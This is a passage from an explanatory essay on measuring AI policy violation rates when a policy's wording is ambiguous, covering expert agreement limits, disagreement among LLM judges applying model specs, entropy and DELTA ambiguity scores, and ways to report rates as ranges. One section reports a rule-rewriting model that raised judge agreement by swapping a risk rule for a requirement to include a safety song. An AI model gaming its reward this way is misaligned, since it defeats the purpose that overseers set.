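Experts can measure a screen's precision only if the policy makes clear which flags are correct. OpenAI's clause on tailored advice that requires a licence leaves this open for many outputs. On a narrow reading, an output counts as advice only if it recommends a specific step, such as halving a dose or withholding rent. A broad reading also includes outputs that interpret someone's symptoms or legal position, or tell them how urgently to see a doctor. A labelling guide can specify which reading to use, but a careful person with only the published clause could defend either.

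Suppose experts read 100,000 randomly chosen outputs and make no mistakes.

| What the output does | Outputs | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Recommends a specific treatment or legal step | 40 | Violation | Violation |
| Interprets a person's symptoms or legal position | 50 | Permitted | Violation |
| Tells a person how urgently to see a professional | 30 | Permitted | Violation |
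| Anything else | 99,880 | Permitted | Permitted |
| **Violation rate** | | **0.04%** | **0.12%** |

The same outputs have a violation rate of 0.04% or 0.12%, depending on how the policy's wording is read. The margin of sampling error is about 0.01 percentage points for the lower rate and 0.02 for the higher one. Labelling ten times as many outputs would cut both margins by about two-thirds but would not narrow the gap between the rates.

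The choice of reading also affects the classifier's scores. A classifier that follows the narrow reading perfectly has 100% recall against narrow labels but 33% against broad ones. A company that switched from the broad reading to the narrow one between two reports could announce a two-thirds drop in violations without having changed its model.

### The highest score a perfect classifier can get

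Suppose two experts agree on 74% of outputs, about as often as the clinicians in OpenAI's study of sensitive conversations did. Assume for now that every output has a true label, that each expert gives it with the same probability *a*, and that their mistakes are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.74

a = (1 + √(2 × 0.74 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.85

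Each expert is right about 85% of the time. A perfect classifier scored against one expert's labels would therefore get about 85%, because the expert's mistakes are counted as the classifier's errors. A classifier that is only as accurate as an expert would score 74%. If a classifier scores 92% against one expert, it has probably learned some of that expert's mistakes.

Testing against the majority verdict of three such experts raises the limit to about 94%, as long as their mistakes are independent. If the two experts share a misconception that makes both wrong on the same 10% of outputs, 74% agreement means that each is right only about 74% of the time.

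The calculation also assumes that experts are equally likely to err on violations and on permitted outputs. That may be roughly true of a test set full of difficult cases, but it can't be true of ordinary traffic, where violations are so rare that an expert who wrongly flagged 15% of permitted outputs would produce far more false flags than correct ones.

The most important assumption behind the 85% limit is that each output has a true label. Suppose one expert reads the advice clause narrowly, another reads it broadly, and neither makes mistakes. On a test set of 100 difficult outputs, they agree on 74 and disagree on 26. The agreement rate is again 74%, but each expert is completely right under their own reading. A classifier that follows the narrow reading scores 100% against the first expert and 74% against the second, so the 85% limit doesn't apply to either score. Adding more experts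 doesn't help, because the majority verdict depends on how many of them happen to read the clause narrowly.

A team can test whether two experts disagree because of random slips or because they read the policy differently by having each expert label the same outputs again a month later. If the cause is random slips, each expert will contradict their own earlier verdicts about as often as they contradict the other expert, whereas experts who read the policy differently will mostly repeat their earlier verdicts.

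### How models read the same policy

Language models given the same policy can disagree about as much as the clinicians did. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full OpenAI Model Spec, along with requests and the responses of five OpenAI models. Each judge could rate a response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Of 5,000 responses, Claude rated 48.1% non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini.

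Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and the kappa for all three was 0.42.

These percentages come from requests that Zhang and colleagues generated to force a choice between two values, such as a request for an exciting story, with no moral lesson, about 14-year-old shoplifters. They therefore don't estimate how often OpenAI's models break the specification in ordinary use.

Claude faulted about 12 percentage points more of the responses than the other judges did, a gap that random slips of the same kind would not explain on their own. Claude wasn't stricter on everything, though. When one user asked for a step-by-step account of a bank's method for approving loans, the model replied that it had no access to any bank's method and offered a simplified teaching example. Claude accepted this, but o3 considered it financial advice and faulted it for lacking a disclaimer, citing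 the specification's section on regulated advice. Claude, but not o3, objected to a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution at a parent's request. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations, not oversights.

How a team combines the judges' verdicts can matter more than which judge it chooses. For the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, the majority of judges faulted all five models' responses in 9.7% of cases. When one judge's objection was enough to fault a response, the figure was 49.4%.

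For some requests, no response could comply with the whole specification, which required models both to assume good intentions and to avoid certain risks. If a possibly dangerous request might come from a legitimate researcher, helping can violate the principle about risk, and refusing can violate the one about good intentions. Either violation counts against the model, even though only a change to the specification's text can prevent it.

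Some disagreement between models comes from their own inconsistency. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had language models apply short written principles to pairs of responses and choose the response that each principle favoured. When two different models both judged that a principle applied, they made the same choice about 73% of the time. A single model that judged the same pairs repeatedly made the same choice only about 81% of the time. Random variation could therefore account for as much as 19 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement between models, leaving about eight for differences in how they interpret the text.

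Clifford and colleagues also kept the principles fixed and compared two ways of combining them. In one, a model read the whole list and chose a response. In the other, a program counted how many principles favoured each response. The two methods agreed 73% of the time, and 78% after the researchers improved the principles. A list of principles doesn't settle what to do when they conflict, so the model applying it has to decide.

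### Texts that divide people also divide models

Models tend to disagree about the same texts that people disagree about. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. Thirteen language models and the three researchers, all doctoral students, followed the same instructions. For each researcher in turn, they called a text clear if the other two agreed on its label and ambiguous if they didn't, then compared the models' labels with that researcher's.

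On the tasks that people labelled fairly consistently, the models' average agreement with the third person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. On the other tasks, it fell from about 0.81 to 0.65.

A classifier's overall score depends on how many ambiguous texts its test set contains. A model that scores 89% on clear texts and 66% on ambiguous ones would score 87% overall if 10% of the test set were ambiguous, but 78% if half of it were. Filling a test set with borderline cases is a sensible way to find problems, but a team that does this should report the scores for clear and ambiguous cases separately.

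People can also disagree about a text that has a right answer, because the answer is hard to work out. To test whether the instructions caused the disagreement, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote them for one task, with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three labellers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also came closer to the human labels. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions. The labellers were seeing the same texts for a second time, so practice may explain part of the rise in their agreement. They had no training or practice sessions, so an experienced team would probably start with higher agreement.

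### Two measures of ambiguity

A team that wants to know which of its clauses are ambiguous can have several readers apply each one to the same outputs and measure how far their verdicts spread. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, use entropy. If a share *p* of readers consider an output a violation, then

entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

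Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the readers split evenly. Suppose five people apply the advice clause to an output that urges a dizzy user to ring the surgery today. Four permit it and one calls it a violation:

entropy = −0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72

With a split of three to two, it would be 0.97. A rule's score is its average entropy over many outputs.

A reader who can't tell whether the clause applies has to guess, and the guess changes the result. DELTA, a measure that Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, proposed in October, deals with this by asking two questions: does the policy permit this case, and does it prohibit it? A reader who answers "yes" and "no" gets a value of 1, and one who answers "no" and "yes" gets 0. If both answers are the same, the value is 0.5. With x̄ as the average value, the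 score for one case is

d = 4 × x̄ × (1 − x̄)

The policy's DELTA score is the average of d over all the cases. Suppose three of the five readers think the clause permits the output, one thinks it prohibits it, and one thinks it does neither. The average value is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7, so d = 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84. This total has two parts:

indecision within readers = 4 × (0.5 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.20

disagreement between readers = 4 × (variance of the values) = 4 × 0.16 = 0.64

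If most of the score comes from indecision, the clause probably doesn't cover the case, and somebody should add a definition. Here, though, most of the score comes from readers who are sure of opposite answers, so somebody has to choose one of those answers.

To validate DELTA, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on speech, ranging from vague promises of a welcoming environment to precise legal tests. Thirty American adults, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged 20 cases from real campus controversies under each policy. A language model made the same judgements while playing a variety of people. The rankings of the policies by ambiguity from the simulated and real readers had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was did considerably worse.

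The researchers then built a set of policies with a misleading tone, including some that sounded decisive but divided readers. DELTA correctly ranked the ten policies that readers should agree on as the ten least ambiguous, while the direct ratings gave nearly the reverse order. Dong and colleagues note that they designed this test to expose the weakness of direct ratings, and that a test designed against DELTA might make it fail too.

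A correlation of 0.48 on 20 policies in one field is encouraging, but not enough to replace human readers. The scores also depend on the cases and the readers, so a company can use DELTA to compare two drafts of its advice clause on the same cases with the same readers, but it can't compare its score with another company's. Nobody has yet tested whether the score predicts real disputes over a policy. Like Binocular Labeling, both measures fail to detect a misreading that everyone shares.

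### Telling judges how to read a rule

He et al. tested whether instructions similar to courts' rules for interpreting laws make language models more consistent. They adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and had five open models judge real chatbot conversations against them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

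The researchers took the five rules on which the models disagreed most and tried 12 instructions on 5,000 conversations. One instruction was to apply the ordinary meaning of the words and ignore the purpose. Another was to do what the rule's designer would have wanted, and a third was to treat any list in the rule as complete. The table shows the average entropy with no instruction and with the instructions that produced the most and the least agreement.

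| The response must... | No instruction | Most agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| recognize a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

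For every rule, at least one instruction reduced disagreement, but the best instruction varied by rule and some slightly increased disagreement. Even the largest improvement, from 0.81 to 0.55, left considerable disagreement. Five judges would produce a score of about 0.54 if they split four to one on three-quarters of the conversations and agreed unanimously on the rest.

Telling models how to read an ambiguous rule doesn't show that the reading is right. For the rule on assumptions about the user, telling the models to read narrowly lowered entropy from 0.59 to 0.47, and telling them to read broadly lowered it to 0.40. A company could get more consistent verdicts with either instruction, but its published violation rate would depend on which one it chose. Leaving the instruction out isn't neutral either, because all five models leaned towards the broad reading on average.

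One of the 56 rules resembles the advice clause. It forbids specific medical advice but allows general discussion. In a separate test with a single model, switching between the 12 instructions barely changed the verdicts on this rule, and entropy never exceeded about 0.04. But most everyday conversations have nothing to do with medicine, so they comply under any reading. The rule could easily look much more ambiguous in a test that used only conversations about health.

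### Does rewriting a rule only change it?

The other remedy He and colleagues tested was rewriting the rule. One judge model applied each rule under all 12 instructions, and a smaller model proposed new wordings. In one version, the researchers repeatedly kept whichever of ten proposals produced the most agreement. In the other, they trained the smaller model with a reward for agreement and a lesser reward for changing few characters. Average entropy for five rules, none of which are in the table, fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

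The search for agreement sometimes succeeded by replacing a difficult rule with an easy one. For example, it turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks for humanity into a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. People can check for a song without much argument, but a song has nothing to do with the rule's purpose. Seven people compared the new wordings with the originals and caught this change.

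The rule on torture and cruelty is a harder case. The original wording required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery, cruelty and degrading treatment. The new wording only required the response to "not promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people thought the meaning was preserved, but the average score was only 0.43 on a scale from −1 (changed) to 1 (preserved).

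A recipe for onion soup doesn't oppose torture, so a literal reader would say it breaks the original rule, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would let it pass. Under the new wording, both would let it pass. The same is true of a neutral history of the rack. The readers now agree largely because the new rule no longer requires an output to oppose torture, so the objection is right here.

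Another proposed wording required responses to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture. All seven people thought this preserved the rule's meaning, but the soup recipe clearly violates it, as does almost everything else a chatbot writes. A company could therefore report a violation rate near 0% or near 100% for the same rule, depending on which wording it chose, and most readers would consider either wording faithful.

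The gentler version is still probably the better rule, because outputs such as recipes shouldn't have to denounce slavery. But that judgment depends on what the company wants, which can't be determined from low entropy. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle that outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone clarifying it has to decide whose idea of freedom counts.

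Before adopting a new wording, a team should apply the old and new versions to the same few hundred outputs and have the policy's owner read every verdict that changed. If the owner approves the changes, the company has a new policy and needs to recalculate earlier violation rates before comparing them with later ones.

### Reasons to leave some wording open

Precise rules can be easy to measure but miss the outputs they were meant to catch, as word lists did. If a company replaced the advice clause with a ban on any output that mentions a dose, labellers would agree almost perfectly, but "stop taking your tablets" would be allowed.

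Open wording also covers cases that nobody foresaw. A ban on harmful medical advice can apply to a new kind of implant, which a list of forbidden sentences would miss. Lawmakers often choose broad standards for this reason, but courts and agencies then publish interpretations, follow earlier decisions and hear appeals, which keeps the standard from meaning something different in every case. He et al. argue that ambiguity is riskier in AI training because it has few such processes.

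People also defend vague wording as a way to get agreement on a policy. Dong and colleagues looked for this effect in four online public consultations and found no consistent tendency for ambiguous statements to win support from both sides. In a separate British experiment, people who read more ambiguous statements were less likely to agree strongly, but opponents weren't noticeably persuaded. These statements came from public debates, so the results may not apply to a company's policy team.

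How loosely a company can word a policy depends on what it does with a verdict. If it suspends accounts for breaking a rule, users need to know beforehand what the rule forbids, but guidance on how warmly a chatbot should answer can be less precise.

### Policies that explain values

The two largest American AI labs moved towards more open wording in 2026. In January, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that replaced a list of principles with explanations of why the model should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's October Model Spec sets out five values meant to help its models use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly cover. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style rules, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The change may be smaller than it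 sounds, since Mowshowitz considers the new specification similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

Explanations can help a reader apply a rule to a case its author didn't foresee, but it is less certain that they help two readers reach the same verdict. In the experiments by He and colleagues, telling models to follow a rule's purpose increased agreement on four of the five rules in the table but slightly reduced it on the rule about human control. A company that explains its values should therefore measure agreement again rather than assume the explanations improved it.

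Values also make a yes-or-no verdict less informative. OpenAI's value of care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and doing work that people can rely on. A response can do this well or badly without clearly breaking a rule. Zhang and colleagues found this problem even with the earlier specification. When a user in danger wanted to build a weapon from household items, all the OpenAI models refused, and the judges passed every response, although only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves.

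A company can still count violations of its firm rules. For the parts that call for judgement, it makes more sense to have the same panel compare responses from two models, or grade them on a scale, and to publish how much the panel's grades vary. Calling the result a "violation rate" would wrongly suggest that these parts of the policy clearly define a violation.

A new specification can also immediately raise the measured violation rate, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report. A judge given the new version in October could fault responses it would have passed in September.

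### Reporting a rate when the wording is unclear

The simplest remedy is to let labellers mark an output as "unclear", which keeps guesses out of the labels and shows which clauses need work. But the fault rate then depends on how the unclear outputs are counted. Zhang and colleagues counted them as faults, while another team might count them as permitted or leave them out. Labellers may also use the option to avoid difficult decisions, so a specialist should check a sample of the outputs they mark unclear.

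Recorded precedents reduce the number of unclear outputs over time. Once a specialist decides that "ring the surgery today" is permitted, labellers can treat similar outputs the same way, and the written reason helps them judge what counts as similar. This suits rules the company wants to keep open, because their meaning can develop case by case. An early mistake can spread to hundreds of later labels, so the company needs a way to overturn a precedent and find the labels that relied on it.

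Naming one person or team as the final interpreter goes further and gives every output a true label by definition. Pinterest's policy experts have this role, for example. The limit on a perfect classifier's score then makes sense again, and accuracy means agreement with the interpreter. The interpreter's consistency now needs checking, which can be done by slipping old cases into new batches. Outsiders have less reason to be satisfied, because a company that interprets its own policy can lower its violation rate by choosing a lenient reading. Publishing the precedents would at least let them see this happen.

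The company can also report the rate as a range. Nakamura and colleagues propose counting all the unclear texts one way and then the other:

lowest rate = clear violations / all outputs = 40 / 100,000 = 0.04%

highest rate = (clear violations + unclear outputs) / all outputs = (40 + 80) / 100,000 = 0.12%

These are the two rates from the start of the section, because the narrow reading permits every unclear output and the broad reading forbids them all. A realistic reading might forbid only some, so its rate would fall between the two. The range doesn't include sampling error, and it will be too narrow if labellers treat a debatable output as clear. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise marking a text as ambiguous whenever a sensible person could defend the other label.

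Experts can't search 100,000 outputs for unclear cases, but several language models can, by flagging the outputs they disagree about. Experts then check a random sample to correct the count. Suppose the models mark 100 outputs as unclear, and experts check a random tenth of the traffic. In that tenth, they find that three of the marked outputs are actually clear, and that the models missed one unclear output. Each correction stands for ten outputs:

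estimated unclear outputs = 100 + 10 × (1 − 3) = 80

With so few corrections, this estimate is rough. One more missed output would raise it to 90.

Of the four remedies, only the range lets people outside the company see how much the published figure depends on interpretation. It takes little extra work and stays narrow when very few outputs are unclear, but if most of the possible violations are unclear, it will be too wide to be of much use, and the company should clarify the clause before spending more on labels.

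A company can still compare models when the range is wide if it reports the rate under each reading. Suppose the next model's rates are 0.03% under the narrow reading and 0.08% under the broad one. The new range overlaps the old one, but the rate has fallen under both readings. If the broad rate had risen to 0.15%, the company could claim an improvement only by choosing the narrow reading.
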